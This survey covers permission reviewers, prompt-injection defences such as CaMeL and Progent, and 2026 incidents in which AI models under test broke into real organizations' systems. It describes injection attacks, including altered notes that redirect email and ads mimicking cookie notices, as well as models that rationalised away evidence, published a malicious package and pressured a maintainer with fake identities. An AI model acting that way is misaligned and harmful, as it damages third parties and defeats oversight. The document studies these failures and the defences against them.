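The second stage prevents most unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from mistakes agents really made. With only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

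Dangerous actions are rare, so even a low rate of wrongful blocks can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. (The 10 is an assumption, not a measurement.)

- Of the 9,990 harmless actions, the reviewer blocks 0.4%, or about 40.
- Of the 10 dangerous actions, it blocks 83%, or 8.3 on average, and lets 1.7 through.

About five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes. With the fast filter alone, the reviewer would block about 850 harmless actions and let 0.7 dangerous ones through. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 of those blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action.

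An unnecessary block usually does little harm, because the agent can try another approach. The harm from a missed action depends on the action. It might delete a scratch file or a production database, but both count the same in the percentages.

### People compared with auto mode

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

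Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

Having a person check the commands as well would have caught few additional commands. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so the testers and auto mode together would have caught 89.6%. In the example above, a person who performed like the testers would have stopped between one and two of the ten dangerous actions.

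Developers might be more careful with their own code than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The study also does not report how often the testers or auto mode would have refused a harmless command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

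Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on how risky the work was.

### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

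Two outside organizations tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, the safety company Apollo Research, worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the reviewer. Apollo then retested the reviewer, partly on attacks it had not shared.

The improved reviewer caught about half of these unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the shared ones. The announcement does not give the versions that Apollo tested.

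Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with auto-review. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026, on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not received. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model.

None of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Without a reviewer, an average of 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

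Most of the difference therefore comes from the models. The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so there was hardly anything left for auto mode to catch. Auto-review had many more attacks to catch, and the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was about 70% lower with it than without. These results are not evidence that auto mode is the better reviewer.

The test also used fixed attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better. Both products used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs. OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

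Willison wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions for running its tests and downloads a second package, which steals data. Both steps look like routine setup, and he doubts any version of auto mode could stop this.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate. In April 2026, the researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, gave 128 requests to Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Each request made the user's general aim clear but tested how far the permission extended.

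In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system also lists a job whose name differs by one letter, which the agent must leave alone. Other tasks involve deleting old code branches, restarting services and removing stored files. For every request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's permission. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

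Part of the problem was that auto mode does not review edits to files in the project folder. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files there. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the list instead. File edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and all 51 that exceeded the user's permission went through.

In many real systems, editing a local list would not cancel a job or delete a stored file, so the test may overstate this problem. But some teams control their servers through files in a project folder, and an edit to those files can have serious consequences once other software applies it. Version control helps only if someone reviews the edit first.

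Unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. Among the 160 actions that auto mode reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's permission and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the others. The choice of cases explains more of the gap. Anthropic collected mistakes from everyday work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. A reviewer without tool results often cannot tell who owns a job, so it has little basis for telling permitted items from forbidden ones. Ji and colleagues say the two rates are not directly comparable, but they do not consider Anthropic's measurement flawed.

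The two results agree in one respect, since Anthropic also found that its reviewer mostly failed on questions of consent. The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous, which may help explain why auto mode did so well there. Nobody gave the ambiguous requests to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would have done better.

Auto mode helped only slightly in the stress test. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no checks. Claude Opus judged the individual actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed on 44. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so its current miss rate on such requests may differ.

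### Commands that hide what they do

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do, which is a problem for reviewers as well as for saved rules. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes a project's old build files and builds it again. A separate file, the Makefile, determines what the command does, so the same command deletes only build files in one project but the source code in another.

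Auto mode's instructions tell the reviewer to consider any script the agent wrote during the session. This does not help with a script that was already in the project, because the reviewer does not receive file contents.

Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper, which decides after running the command.

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
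3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

In 102 test tasks, a project's own tools secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer inside Claude Code. On harmless copies of the same tasks, auto mode blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of cases and Caper blocked it in 2%.

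Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the rates may not apply to Anthropic's auto mode. The large difference still suggests that the reviewer's errors came more from missing information than from too little caution. When Wu and colleagues had a model predict a command's effects instead of observing them, that version prevented about as much harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless copies.

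Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the container, so it depends on the network restriction. It also covers only shell commands. A malicious program could detect that it is running in a test or delay its harmful behavior, and the benchmarks did not include attackers who tried this.

### Keeping a person for some decisions

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Claude Code, a user can save a rule that requires Claude Code to ask for approval before using a particular tool, such as the one that deploys a website. Auto mode then handles the use of other tools, but according to Anthropic, no mode approves that tool automatically.

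OpenAI advises users who get too many review requests to first adjust the sandbox so that routine work does not need approval, for instance by making one more folder writable. But fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

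## Rules fixed before untrusted data is read: CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. One model writes a program from the user's request alone, before untrusted text can affect it. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks every tool call against fixed rules. An automatic reviewer, by contrast, judges actions that untrusted text may already have influenced, and it sometimes misjudges them.

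### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. As in the earlier invoice example, a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, and the planning model that uses the tools never does. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts that Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in this pattern. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, anyone who can edit the document can choose the address, and the planning model then uses it even though it never read the attack.

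CaMeL deals with this by tracking where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together.

- The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
- The quarantined model extracts information from documents when the program calls it. It returns a value, such as a date or an email address, which the planning model never reads.
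- The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and a value derived from untrusted data stays marked as untrusted.
- The policies are short Python functions that the interpreter runs before tool calls. Each one takes the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, and CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". In older security work, a capability is an unforgeable token that lets its holder use a particular resource.

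### One request, with honest and altered notes

Debenedetti and colleagues illustrate the design with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planning model has not read the notes, but it can still write a program like this one:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
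address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, Email)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the notes and the document are both shared with Bob, and the policy for `send_email` requires every recipient to have permission to read the attachment. If no one has tampered with the notes, the program runs as follows.

1. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them with their source and permitted readers.
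2. The quarantined model returns the document's name and `bob@example.com`. Both values carry a tag showing that they came from the notes.
3. The interpreter fetches the document and tags it with its permitted readers, who include Bob.
4. The interpreter runs the policy for `send_email`. Bob is a permitted reader, so the email goes out.

Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes with `mallory@example.net` and added an instruction to forward the whole folder. The added instruction has no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards a folder and the quarantined model has no tools.

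The false address gets further because it is a valid email address, so it passes the format check when the quarantined model returns it. The interpreter then fetches the document as before. The policy check before `send_email` stops the attack because Mallory is not a permitted reader of the document. Without that policy, the two-model design would have sent Mallory the document.

An operator can have the system ask the user at this point instead of refusing. The protection then depends on the user noticing the strange address.

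The policy does not stop every change to the notes. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with that of a colleague who can already open the document, the email goes to the wrong person. If the attacker changes the document's name to another file that Bob may read, Bob gets the wrong file. A stricter policy could reject any recipient whose address came from the notes, but it would also block the legitimate request.

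### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated offices, bank accounts, Slack channels and travel services, with 629 security cases, each combining a task with a planted instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaMeL paper's results, in which CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

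AgentDojo counted two successful attacks against CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains both. In one, the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to prevent such attacks. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

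Other researchers have found the same strong security but much lower usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a rerun using an adapted version of the released CaMeL code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw solved 59.

Part of the reason may be that the planning model has a harder job in CaMeL. An ordinary agent can look at each result before choosing its next step, but CaMeL's planner must write a complete, valid program in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that in tests with MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL often resisted the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of 5,581 such cases, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped with a message. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or add instructions.

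Enforcing policies also reduces the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed the task in only 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as with policies off.

In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack in the same tests, the attack needed a tool that the user's task did not, so a program written in advance would normally never call it. Policies matter mainly in the other 47, but even with policies off, one of the models resisted the attack in 138 of 141 runs of those combinations. On this benchmark, then, the policies stopped few additional attacks relative to the number of user tasks they caused to fail.

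The policies might be more useful against a real attacker, who can adapt, than in AgentDojo, where the attacks are fixed. Narisetty and colleagues point out that many earlier defenses looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. When other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve of those defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. CaMeL's checks should be harder to defeat because they do not depend on a model recognizing an attack, but Narisetty and colleagues found no comparable independent test of such designs.

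### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent makes only tool calls that the program allows. Under the definition in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the planning model fixes the possible sequences of tool calls using only trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of those sequences the agent follows but cannot add a new one. CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter applies the policies to the tool calls.

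This leaves an attacker several ways to do harm. One is to supply false content that changes no action, which the guarantee does not cover. If a user asks for a summary of a report that contains false figures, the program runs as planned and passes the false figures on to the user.

An attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to anticipate what may appear on the screen, so its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the program included a step for dismissing such notices. Policies help little here because whether a click is harmful depends on what is under the pointer. The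 adapted agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

The policies can be wrong. Someone has to write them and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts ordinary users can do this well. For example, a policy that trusts every address in the user's contact list fails if an attacker can add a contact. The tags can also be wrong if the data is mislabeled at the start. CaMeL treats the user's message as trusted, so it would accept the hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons as genuine requests.

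The tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" only if a secret bank balance is below a threshold. If the balance is higher, the program skips that line and the interpreter does not mark the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. Garby and colleagues described this weakness in CaMeL and built an alternative interpreter with computer-checked proofs that rule it out.

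### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best when the user's request already determines the steps. With a request such as "Do what Alice's email asks", the steps depend on the email, so the planner cannot choose the necessary tools in advance.

A planning model can try to get around this. In Garby and colleagues' tests, one task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The program satisfied control-flow integrity because it contained every possible call, but it gave the file's author control of the agent. Two attacks succeeded this way when the policies were off.

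Another approach is to ask the user to approve actions that depend on untrusted text, but this brings back the approval fatigue the design was meant to reduce.

Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, lets the planner write exceptions that treat a particular value as trusted, such as the account number on a bill the user has asked it to pay. The planner has to write the exception before the agent reads the bill, and a reviewer can find it in the program. Randori solved about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies on, and resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

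Both failures came from the same case, in which the user told the agent to make the payment described in a file, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking the data's source does not help here because the user had authorized a payment based on that source. A limit on the amount or a list of approved payees might prevent the loss.

### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee also assumes a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with CaMeL's policies turned off. A coordinating agent requested job applicants' details from a database agent, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the database made the notification agent also email the summary to an outsider.

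Each agent followed its own program. The coordinating agent never read the planted text, but its program inserted the summary into the notification agent's instructions, which the notification agent treated as trusted. The text had lost its untrusted label as it passed between the agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a protocol that sends instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new protocol. Agents completed fewer tasks under the protocol, though the drop was smaller for more capable models.

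### A rule engine as a function

CaMeL's policies are one example of a rule engine, software that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, which describes a harness for agents, define the decision as a function:

*D*(*t*, *a*, *s*, *P*) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}

Here *t* is the tool, *a* its arguments, *s* the current state and *P* the policy. The state can include anything the harness tracks, such as the permission mode or CaMeL's tags. The function always returns the same result for the same four inputs, but a reviewer that uses a language model may not.

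Several rules may match the same call, so the engine needs an order of precedence. A cautious engine works as follows.

1. If any matching rule denies the call, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if any matching rule requires approval, ask the user.
3. Otherwise, if a matching rule allows the call, allow it.
4. If no rule matches, deny it.

A company might allow its agent to email anyone at `example.com` but forbid it to email `press@example.com`. A message to the press office matches both rules. If denials take precedence, the engine blocks the message regardless of the order of the rules. An engine that applies the first matching rule allows the message if the broad permission is listed first.

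Agentao uses both methods. It first checks its built-in prohibitions and any denials for the current run, then applies the first matching rule from the host application. If no rule matches, it allows the call unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation. An administrator who assumes that every denial takes precedence could therefore allow a call they meant to block.

### Rules for individual tools

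Progent, a rule language for tool calls, follows the cautious order: it checks denials first and blocks a call when no rule matches. Shi, He and colleagues (*Progent*, 2025) designed it so that developers can add it to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires a different kind of agent. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`.

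Few users would write such rules for every request, so a language model drafts them from the user's task. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the old one already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval. An injected instruction may mislead the model that drafts the rules, but it can't add a permission without that approval.

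With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with a simulated careless user who approved every request for more permissions. Most of this reduction came from the initial rules, which were set before the agent had read anything untrusted and lowered the rate to 2.5% on their own. Only 6% of the later changes to the rules needed approval.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security tools, repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to mislead the rule-writing model succeeded no more often, at 2.6%, though they caution that their attack may have been weak. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

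Progent does not track where an argument came from. In the example of Bob's document, if the initial rules allow email to any address, they already permit Mallory's. After reading the altered notes, the model could propose restricting email to Mallory alone, and the solver would accept this because it adds no permission. If the initial rules forbid email, sending the document requires approval, so the user has a chance to notice the address. Shi and colleagues also treat as out of scope attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, and false text in the agent's answers.

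### Permissions that end during a task

A coding agent may need to edit a file in only one step of a task. If it keeps the permission after that step, a later mistake or prompt injection can lead it to misuse the permission. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which withdraws such permissions during the task. A contract written in advance lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request and which events end each temporary permission.

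In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file over to a second file.

1. At the start, the agent can use the first file and its tests.
2. It asks to read an unrelated note. PORTICO refuses, because the contract does not cover the note.
3. It asks for access to the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues temporary tokens for reading and editing it. These are capabilities in the older sense.
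4. The agent makes the edit, and the tests pass. PORTICO cancels the tokens.
5. The agent tries to use an old token. PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks, but PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that withdrawal works as designed, but it does not measure how often agents would misuse an old permission in practice. Withdrawal also leaves anything the agent has already read in its context, including any secret from the second file.

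### Checking a program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so a program can fail after some of its actions have taken effect. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It maps all the paths the program could take, then uses a tool called a model checker to search them for rule violations.

For instance, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If any path through the program disconnects the computer without an approval step, CaMeLoT rejects the program and describes that path to the planning model, which can then add the missing step. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs. CaMeL's checks during the run handle rules that depend on actual values, such as whether Bob may read a particular document.

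*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Scala compiler for a similar purpose. The agent's model writes Scala code, and the compiler checks all of it before any runs. In one example, the code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the surrounding program requires a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. An agent that ran Python line by line would have subtracted the 50 before reaching the error.

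The compiler can also restrict the code to the tools and data available at that point in the program. LACUNA does not keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the code, so an injected instruction can still make the code misuse any tool available to it. With a capable model, LACUNA solved 76% of 392 customer-service and similar tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent, but this result does not measure resistance to attack.

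### Shell commands

Rules about tools and arguments work best when each tool does one thing. For example, a rule can check the recipient of a `send_email` call, but the text of a shell command may not show what the command will do, as in the earlier Makefile example.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of rules modeled on CaMeL and Progent, applied to agents that use shell commands. Neither set of rules measurably improved security. With the Progent rules, successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four models with task results completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks. The CaMeL-style rules reduced task completion less but left the attack rate about the same. These were simplified adaptations, and the CaMeL version omitted the interpreter and the quarantined model, so the results do not apply to the full designs. They do suggest that a coding agent with a general-purpose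 shell still needs the operating system to enforce file and network limits.

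## Misconfigured isolation: Anthropic's 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the real systems of three organizations. The tests should have run without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models did not have to bypass a network restriction.

### The intended environment and the real one

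Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments where the incidents happened. Anthropic ran the models without the filters that its released products use to block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

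According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. They set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But machines in the test environments had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed.

The false statement in the prompt made the open connection more dangerous. A model told that it has no internet access can easily conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. A realistic target does not prove otherwise, because security tests often include realistic details. In one test, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website.

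Some early coverage described the incidents as escapes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. By contrast, in the incident OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, models exploited an unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment.

### How Anthropic found the incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its security tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

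The search covered 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered a real organization's systems. If every run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 4% in 1,000 runs, 63% in 23,500 and 99.8% in 141,006. A developer who tried the tests 1,000 times would therefore probably see no intrusions, even though several should be expected at Anthropic's scale.

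Real runs are not independent, and the risk varied widely between them. Four of the six runs came from the test with the shared company name, and all four hit the same organization. Runs in a properly sealed environment carried almost none of this risk, so the rate in the open environments must have been higher than the average of one in 23,500.

Reading a sample of the records afterward is an unreliable way to catch such rare events. Anthropic generally did this with its high-risk tests, though it monitored some of them live. A random 10% sample would have had about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of missing all six runs. The open connection was much easier to find. It was presumably there whenever the affected tests ran, so one attempt to connect to an outside address could have revealed it before any model did harm.

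The first search also missed some records. In August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found more runs with internet access. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems. This brought the total to seven runs and showed that the problem had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The one-in-23,500 rate covers only the first search.

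Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because in many of these transcripts nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

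### When the targets looked real

The three models in the July report behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and continued the attack. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

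Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 outside systems ran it before the registry removed it. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered.

The third model, an internal research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Later it realized that it had entered a system with no connection to the exercise and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic had at first found the decision encouraging because this was the newest of the three models.

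Anthropic has studied the Opus 4.6 incident less closely. The model attacked outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task, so a working way to abort might have prevented the harm.

The Mythos 5 run received the most scrutiny. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from only about 1% of them. It could recognize the evidence, but the rest of its context pushed it toward concluding that the system was not real.

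Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of the replays, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. The figure rose back to about 40% after the harness compacted the context for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record of the model's own work was influencing its answers.

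Clearer signs that the target was real did not reliably stop the model. When it saw them just before committing to its plan, the share of replays in which it recognized that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs. It abandoned the original route every time only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

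### Operational failure and misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had received false information and had arguably been reasonable to believe it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) also blamed the models' recklessness and their motivated reasoning, which let them explain away evidence. In September, Anthropic confirmed this explanation with the experiments above. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

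The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lay in the test supply chain, since all four incidents occurred in environments from the same partner. That explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, or why Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that it could interpret correctly when shown only that evidence.

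Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. For a sandbox designer, the fault described in the July reading is therefore the one to fix first. The later reading matters because a seal can fail without anyone noticing, and then the outcome depends on the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

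Most of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its work, and signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's internal risk report for August in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from that report, so their review is not an independent investigation of the incidents.

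Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and that the agents needed to download tools. The developers' filters against hacking were off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

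The institute ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

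About 8% of the British runs included unauthorized actions. That rate is of little use for comparing the British test with Anthropic's, because the British agents always had internet access, while Anthropic's search covered many tests that were properly sealed. Each British agent had its own virtual machine, but the agents could still communicate through the internet, so the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

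The virtual machines otherwise worked as intended. No agent tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems.

The unauthorized activity began on July 25, but the institute didn't notice it until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Nothing had been monitoring the test itself as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Mistakes in the setup contributed to the incidents. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented every incident.

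The institute later ran its own simulated versions of the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. This incident is separate from those METR is investigating, but the findings give outside support to Anthropic's later interpretation.

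### Anthropic's rules for test partners

Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. On August 31 it published practices for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and asked all of them to commit to these practices. Anthropic follows the same practices internally.

**Checking the isolation.** Tests should run without internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. This addresses the direct cause of the incidents. The check has to include every machine the agent may use during the exercise, because isolating the machine where the agent starts does not help if the agent can enter another one that has internet access.

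Before running a test, partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. It first examines the configuration and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. This may reveal a flaw that a simple connection test would miss, but neither check can prove that no way out exists. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

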